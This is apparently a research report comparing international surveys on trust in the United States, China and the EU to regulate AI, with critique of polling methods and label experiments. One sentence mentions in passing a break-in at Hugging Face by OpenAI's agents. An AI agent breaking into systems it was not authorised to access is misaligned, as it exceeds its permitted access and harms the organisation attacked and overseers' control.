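*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's largest comparison of views on AI regulation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and surveyed 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure (Pew Research Center, 2025).

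Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55% of people had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. Distrust was lowest for people's own country, at 32%, and highest for China, at 60%.

The table shows the share of people in each country who have a lot of trust or some trust. The second column shows which country more people put ahead in Public First's 2026 poll, with a dash where Public First did not poll.

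| Country | Seen as ahead | Trust US to regulate | Trust China to regulate | Trust EU to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Canada | China | 33% | 17% | 57% |
| Mexico | China | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| Argentina | – | 35% | 39% | 31% |
| Brazil | China | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | China | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| France | China | 21% | 17% | 47% |
| Germany | China | 33% | 23% | 71% |
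| Greece | – | 37% | 34% | 38% |
| Hungary | – | 56% | 43% | 56% |
| Italy | – | 32% | 33% | 42% |
| Netherlands | – | 35% | 25% | 68% |
| Poland | China | 37% | 13% | 44% |
| Spain | – | 34% | 31% | 61% |
| Sweden | – | 25% | 15% | 54% |
| Israel | – | 70% | 22% | 54% |
| Turkey | – | 23% | 32% | 36% |
| India | US | 64% | 27% | 44% |
| Indonesia | China | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| Japan | US | 41% | 7% | 43% |
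| South Korea | – | 58% | 21% | 53% |
| Australia | – | 30% | 15% | 59% |
| Kenya | – | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Nigeria | China | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| South Africa | China | 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Median | – | 37% | 27% | 53% |

Trust in China ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria, and trust in the United States from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria. Trust in the EU was highest in Nigeria (72%) and Germany (71%) and lowest in Brazil (26%).

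The United States had the higher share in 18 countries and China in six, with a tie in Nigeria. Some of these leads are too small to rely on. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Pew interviewed about 1,180 people in each country outside the United States. For a result near 50%, a perfect random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and real surveys have a somewhat larger one. Italy's one-point preference for China and Kenya's one-point preference for the United States are therefore effectively ties. China's lead was clear in Mexico (14 points), Indonesia (10) and Turkey (9), and fairly clear in South Africa (7).

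Ten of the countries where more people put China ahead also appear in Pew's survey. In six of them (Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), more people trusted the United States than China to regulate AI, although Brazil's difference was small. China led on both questions only in Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa.

Pew and Public First agree more closely on how the two countries compare than their headline numbers suggest. In the 13 countries both polled, Pew's net trust averages about −1 for the United States and −22 for China, a gap of 21 points. Public First's figures are +16 and −8, a gap of 24 points. The gaps are similar even though Public First asked about models rather than governments, polled a year later, and found much more positive views of both countries.

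Trusting a country to regulate AI is also different from liking its AI or its rules. Someone in Paris may like ChatGPT but think that Washington does too little to control it. Another person may trust China to regulate AI effectively because its government clearly controls what chatbots write, but not want to live under those rules.

In September 2026, Pew published results from a newer survey of 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, notes that the question on regulation covered only 12 countries and regions. In the seven middle-income places among them, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*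 (2026). China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

The difference between this 43% and the 27% of 2025 is weak evidence that trust in China rose sharply, because the 27% comes mostly from rich countries and the 2025 survey included none of the five places that put China first. A fairer comparison uses only the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey.

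| Median trust to regulate AI | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine middle-income countries, 2025 | 39% | 50% | 42% |
| Seven middle-income countries and territories, 2026 | 43% | 35% | 34% |

China's median is about the same in both groups, but the US figure differs greatly. Part of that difference may be a real fall, since Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that opinion of the United States has generally worsened. Part must come from surveying different countries. The two causes can only be separated by repeating the question in the countries surveyed in 2025.

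### Differences within regions

**Europe.** Europeans are wary of both the United States and China. Of the ten European countries in Pew's 2025 survey, Hungary was the only one where more people trusted the United States than distrusted it, and trust in China did not exceed distrust in any of them. In France, 71% distrusted the United States and 74% distrusted China. Poland had the largest gap in trust, with 37% trusting the United States and 13% trusting China.

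About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians did. Just 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

**Africa.** In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 79% trusted China, while 11% distrusted each. Fewer Nigerians (46%) trusted their own country. Kenyans were also positive about both, while South Africans leaned towards China and were more divided about the United States, which 35% distrusted. These answers give Nigerian and Kenyan officials little reason to favour US over Chinese suppliers, or the reverse. Sunbird's switch between Qwen and Gemma in Uganda is consistent with this, although Pew did not survey Ugandans.

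Of the three Latin American countries surveyed, only Mexico clearly favoured China. In Mexico, 49% trusted China to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States and 60% distrusted it. Brazilians and Argentines were close to evenly split between the two, and many weren't sure. In Argentina, 24% were unsure about China and 24% about the United States. All three publics trusted the EU less than the median country did.

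**Asia and the Pacific.** Indians trusted the United States over China by 64% to 27%, and South Koreans by 58% to 21%. Japanese respondents had almost no trust in China, and 20% weren't sure. More Australians distrusted China (82%) than the United States (67%).

Opinion in Southeast Asia differs by country. Indonesians thought China was ahead in AI and trusted it more to regulate AI, though over half trusted the United States as well. Malaysians trusted China most in Pew's 2026 survey. Singaporeans put China ahead in Public First's poll, and Vietnamese respondents put the United States ahead. The region shares an enthusiasm for AI in general, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks among the highest in the world.

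**China.** Neither Public First nor Pew's 2025 survey included people in China. An Edelman poll found that 87% of people there trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). Edelman asked about AI in general, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so most Chinese respondents must have been thinking of assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The 87% is therefore probably close to the share who trust Chinese AI, but it doesn't measure trust in Claude or ChatGPT. Some respondents may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust a technology their government promotes.

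For the same reason, the American figure mostly reflects opinions of American AI. The gap between 87% and 32% does not show a worldwide preference for Chinese models, because hardly any respondents were choosing between Chinese and American ones.

### How these surveys mislead

**Online samples.** In 2025, Pew interviewed people face to face in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and several other countries. Commercial pollsters often work online, which is far cheaper. For a January 2025 poll, Ipsos (2025) interviewed people in Nigeria, India, South Africa and Mexico through online panels and "river sampling", which means inviting people who happen to be browsing a website. People without internet access can't take part in online polls.

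Public First probably worked this way too. Its *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,004 British adults, whose answers the firm weighted by raking. In raking, a program adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the population on age and sex, then on region, then on social class, and repeats these steps until all of them match at once.

Raking, which weights a sample to match the population, adjusts only for the characteristics included in it. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are online, and 60% of those online trust Chinese AI, compared with 30% of those offline. An online poll would report 60%, but the true figure would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 42%. Weighting by age and region would reduce this error only to the extent that they predict who is online.

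The error should be small in Britain, where nearly everyone has internet access, but could be large in Nigeria. It probably inflates trust in both the United States and China, because Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, and that excited people tend to trust both countries more. This may partly explain why Public First's net trust figures are so much higher than Pew's. The error would distort the ranking of the two countries much less than the trust figures themselves.

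Face-to-face surveys reach people who are offline, but many of them know little about AI. In Kenya, 12% of adults told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, 36% a little and 49% nothing at all. Yet 80% gave a definite answer when asked whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. So at least 32% gave an opinion on US regulation of a technology they had not reported hearing or reading about.

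The same arithmetic gives at least 33% in Indonesia and 35% in India. Those respondents were probably giving their opinion of the United States. Their answers may matter to a diplomat, but a health ministry can't use them to learn how patients would react to an AI system they had used.

Similar shares of respondents in Japan (41%) and Greece (37%) trusted the United States, but 27% of Japanese respondents weren't sure, compared with 4% of Greeks. The rest in each country expressed distrust, so net trust was +9 in Japan and −21 in Greece.

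Pollsters can also shift the result by how they count people who aren't sure. In Pew's survey, 41% of people in Japan trusted the United States on AI. If Pew had dropped everyone who wasn't sure, that figure would have been 56%, and newspapers could have reported that most Japanese people did. To interpret a single percentage, a reader also needs the share that distrusts the country and the share that didn't answer.

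Pew's median gives every country equal weight, so India, with about a sixth of the world's people, counts the same as Greece. Sixteen of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey are rich, so the 27% median for China mainly reflects opinion in rich countries. It is not the share of people in those 25 countries, or in the world, who trust China.

Pew began its 2025 interviews 12 days before DeepSeek released R1, so some people answered before they could have heard about the model that made Chinese AI famous. Pew conducted its June 2026 survey of Americans entirely during the weeks when Anthropic had switched off Claude Fable 5 on the US government's order, which may have made the American lead seem less secure to people following the news.

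Public First published its results three days after that order, so it must have done nearly all its interviews beforehand, and foreign politicians' complaints about an American "kill switch" can hardly have influenced the answers. Pew also finished its international survey in June. Both polls therefore predate Kimi K3, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the mathematical proofs of the autumn. Kimi K3 and the break-in could plausibly have raised China's standing, and the proofs could have raised America's.

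## Why opinions differ between countries

In Pew's 2025 survey, 79% of Nigerian adults and 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI effectively. Pew asked both groups about the same government and technology, so most of the difference must come from the respondents. They may have been judging China as a country, AI in general, or the chatbots on their phones.

Each possible explanation for these differences predicts something different. If people's opinion of a country shapes their view of its AI, that view should change when the country becomes more or less popular, even if its models stay the same. If people are judging AI in general, those who dislike it should rate both American and Chinese models poorly. If experience matters most, people who use the products should have different opinions from people who have never tried them.

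### Opinion of the country

Pew Research Center asked 42,151 adults in 36 countries and territories, between 8 February and 13 May 2026, whether they had a favourable opinion of the United States and of China. In 25 of the 36, more people had a favourable opinion of China than of the United States, according to Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026). The United States led only in Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. Pew had never found China ahead in about 20 years of polling. In the 20 countries it has polled every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable opinion of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%.

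Laura Silver, one of the Pew researchers, attributes the change to the war in Iran, President Trump's demand for Greenland, the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader and the fading memory of the pandemic. None of these concerns AI, but if views of AI follow views of countries, they could still lead a clinic's patients to view Qwen more favorably.

People who like a country are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports this pattern in every country surveyed. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable one. The corresponding figures for trust in China were 55% and 21%.

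The pattern also holds between countries. Across the 24 foreign countries in the 2025 AI survey, China's lead or deficit against the United States on AI regulation has a correlation of about 0.9 with its lead or deficit in general favourability in 2026, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation is still about 0.7 without Israel, Japan, India and South Korea, the four countries that lean most strongly towards the United States.

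Opinion about whether the United States or China is ahead in AI also follows which country people prefer, although this is a question of fact. Among the 13 foreign countries covered by both Pew's 2026 survey and Public First's poll, India and Japan preferred the United States and thought it was ahead. Only Poland clearly preferred the United States but thought China was ahead.

A tougher test is whether the countries that moved furthest towards China now rate its AI higher. The move can be measured as:

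swing = (China − US favourability in 2026) − (China − US favourability in 2023)

The table covers the 12 countries where Pew found that opinion of both powers had changed by at least 8 points.

| Country | Favourable to US, 2023 → 2026 | Favourable to China, 2023 → 2026 | Swing to China | China minus US, trust to regulate AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 57% → 33% | 14% → 44% | 54 | −16 |
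| Spain | 55% → 30% | 28% → 54% | 51 | −3 |
| Sweden | 55% → 19% | 12% → 27% | 51 | −10 |
| Indonesia | 55% → 29% | 49% → 72% | 49 | +10 |
| Netherlands | 58% → 25% | 20% → 34% | 47 | −10 |
| Australia | 52% → 24% | 13% → 31% | 46 | −15 |
| Germany | 57% → 27% | 19% → 33% | 44 | −10 |
| Italy | 60% → 31% | 36% → 51% | 44 | +1 |
| France | 52% → 27% | 22% → 36% | 39 | −4 |
| United Kingdom | 59% → 41% | 27% → 46% | 37 | −13 |
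| Greece | 56% → 37% | 40% → 55% | 34 | −3 |
| Argentina | 52% → 44% | 40% → 50% | 18 | +4 |

Countries with a bigger swing did not trust China more on AI. The correlation is about −0.35, but with only 12 countries, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.58 in either direction one time in 20, so this one means little. The test is also poor, since Canada and Sweden swung so far partly because they started out so favourable to the United States, and Pew asked about AI in early 2025, before the swing was complete.

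The right test would compare changes in opinion of AI with changes in opinion of the country, so Pew would have to repeat its 2025 AI question in the same countries. In 2025 the median for the United States was 10 points above China's both for favourability (48% against 38%) and for regulating AI. By 2026 China led by 10 points on favourability. If opinion of AI simply follows opinion of the country, China should now also lead on regulating AI in most of those countries.

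Even that wouldn't prove which came first. Chinese AI may have improved China's image a little, or something else may have influenced both. Japan, India, South Korea and the Philippines all have security worries about China that could affect every answer people there give about it.

Two other Pew questions are closer to AI buyers' concerns. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% thought the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, against 45% for China. Pew finished the survey a month before Washington cut off Claude Fable 5, so the order confirmed what many people already suspected. The United States still rates better on personal freedoms. In South Korea, 51% thought the US government respects its people's freedoms and 10% thought China's does, which fits Korean firms' fear of data leaks from Chinese services.

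### Attitudes to AI itself

Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman poll in which 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In the same poll, 54% in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

Other polls also show that Americans are unusually gloomy. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

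How pessimistic the rest of the world seems about AI depends on the question asked. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more people told Gallup they had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that Western countries worry most. But when Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries in 2025 to choose between concern and excitement, more people chose excitement in only two, Israel and South Korea. The polls differed in wording as well as in the countries they covered, and someone can feel positive about a technology while being more concerned than excited about its growing part in daily life.

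Asking about one product in many countries removes some of this difficulty. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the polling firm Morning Consult's net trust scores for ChatGPT in 28 countries, which range from +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India to +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. People evidently can separate an American product from the American government. ChatGPT scores +39 in Turkey, although only 13% of Turks have a favourable opinion of the United States and 23% trust it to regulate AI. In Mexico, ChatGPT scores +48, while 24% trust the United States to regulate AI.

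It is harder to say how people who trust their own country's AI would feel about a rival country's. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese users and found that those with more trust in institutions felt more warmly towards DeepSeek and judged it more favourably against ChatGPT. Some of the 87% in China therefore probably reflects trust in the Chinese system, which would not carry over to Claude. Similarly, some American distrust of AI may be distrust of the US government. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, against an international average of 54%.

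One person can trust both countries' models for different purposes. A Chinese graduate student interviewed for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* uses DeepSeek because she would rather keep her data in China. When she wants to complain about her university, she uses ChatGPT so that the Chinese government won't know what she said. She is choosing which government might read the conversation, and a poll with a single trust rating would not show this.

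Despite the political argument about DeepSeek, 68% of Americans had no opinion of the company in Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, while 16% trusted it and 16% distrusted it. Its net trust score of zero was well below those of Google's Gemini (+23) and OpenAI (+9), but slightly above that of xAI, Elon Musk's American company.

### Experience and price

Trust in AI has risen with use in Japan, but not consistently in the United States. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users by about 15 percentage points between April 2025 and April 2026, and trust in both rose. In the United States, Laughlin reports that the share of people using chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but average net trust in ten AI brands peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The fall coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI and of chatbots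 harming people's mental health. Using AI may still build trust, but it can't have been the only influence on trust.

People who choose models for work are far more open to Chinese ones than the general public is. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a 2025 Artificial Analysis survey of more than 1,000 AI users. In that survey, 71% of US respondents and 87% of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models, though more than half would do so only if the models ran outside China. In Pew's survey that year, 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI.

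The two figures are compatible because a Chinese model hosted in Frankfurt sends no data to Beijing. Developers also pay for every token, so they have a reason to try the cheaper model, while most of the public uses free apps and saves nothing by switching. Both attitudes appear in South Korea, where only 21% of people trusted China to regulate AI, but developers built half of their new published models on Chinese ones.

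The Artificial Analysis respondents were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average citizen to begin with, so their answers can't show that experience changed their opinions. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people in several countries a free subscription to a Chinese or an American assistant for a few months, and polling everyone before and after.

### The same chatbot with two labels

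Experiments can isolate the effect of the country's name by keeping the product the same. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested 403 American adults in April 2026. Half read about "DiscoveryAI", a new model from an American company, and half about "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated how much they trusted the model, then debated it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's opinion.

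The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations. This is the belief that the model is honest and means well. The label did not change how competent people expected the model to be.

The label's effect is small compared with the differences in polls. If trust follows a bell curve, the gap between the 44% of Americans who trusted the US to regulate AI and the 13% who trusted China to do so is about one standard deviation, nearly four times the label's effect. Much of what polls measure therefore seems to be views of governments, which may matter little when a person uses a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the experiment described an invented company in flattering terms and asked for no private data.

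The reluctance also disappeared once the debate began. Agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the country labels. The study was large enough to rule out a difference in persuasion bigger than 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin. The researchers excluded 40 people who failed a memory check on the label and the model's name.

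Giving people a specific reason to distrust a model may make them harder to persuade than telling them which country it comes from. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those who first read that it was politically biased against them changed their minds less. Telling users that a Chinese model avoids certain subjects could therefore protect them more than a "made in China" notice would, though neither experiment tested that.

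Americans' reaction to a Chinese label is also weak evidence of how Nigerians or Chinese people would react to an American one. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) ran a version of the label experiment that attributed the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the country it represents, and that the same nationalist feeling lowers their opinion of foreign systems and raises their opinion of domestic ones. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the result can't be compared with the American figure of 0.26.

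### Age, politics and income

Younger adults trusted China on AI more than older ones did in 19 of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey. In Spain, 54% of those under 35 did, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. In several countries, older people were also more likely to say they weren't sure, which lowers the share who trust China without raising the share who distrust it. Age can't explain the differences between countries, though. 69% of Nigerians aged 50 and over trusted China, compared with 17% of Japanese under 35.

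Political views matter more for opinion of the United States. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted it on AI more than people on the left did. In Australia, 53% on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. Brazil's left and right disagree about both powers. In 2026, 58% of Brazilians on the right and 30% on the left had a favourable opinion of the United States, while 40% on the right and 57% on the left had a favourable opinion of China. A country with a national average near 50% can contain two groups that would react to the same supplier in opposite ways.

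Richer people seem to view AI more favorably than poorer people in the same country, but people in rich countries are less positive about it than people in poorer ones. In Laughlin's figures, Americans in households earning at least $100,000 gave AI brands an average net trust of 24, compared with 8 among those in households earning under $50,000. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most optimistic in Public First's poll, often because they expected economic growth, whereas people in rich countries worried about losing office and entry-level jobs.

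Part of the difference between countries may come from how the polls were conducted. Morning Consult polls online, which probably inflates trust in poor countries. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, Nigerians were slightly more concerned than excited about AI. That is hard to reconcile with a score of +80 for ChatGPT, unless many of the people Pew reached have never used ChatGPT.

### What Americans think is at stake

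Americans disagree about how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 43% thought it extremely or very important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all.

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% |
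| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% |
| Women | 36% |
| Men | 50% |

Republicans and men were also more likely than Democrats and women to think the United States already leads, so some people's hopes may be influencing what they believe. Dahlkamp reports that in 2025, more Americans aged 18 to 24 thought AI would make society better than thought it would make society worse, by a margin of 4 points. A year later, more thought it would make society worse, by 13 points. People who expect AI to do harm have little reason to care which country builds the best version.

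About half of Americans (51%) expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow the gap. Another 16% thought it would make little difference, and 25% weren't sure. Democrats (60%) expected a wider gap more often than Republicans (45%), and graduates (62%) more often than people without a degree (46%). Microsoft estimates that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South grew again in the spring of 2026, which so far supports the majority view.
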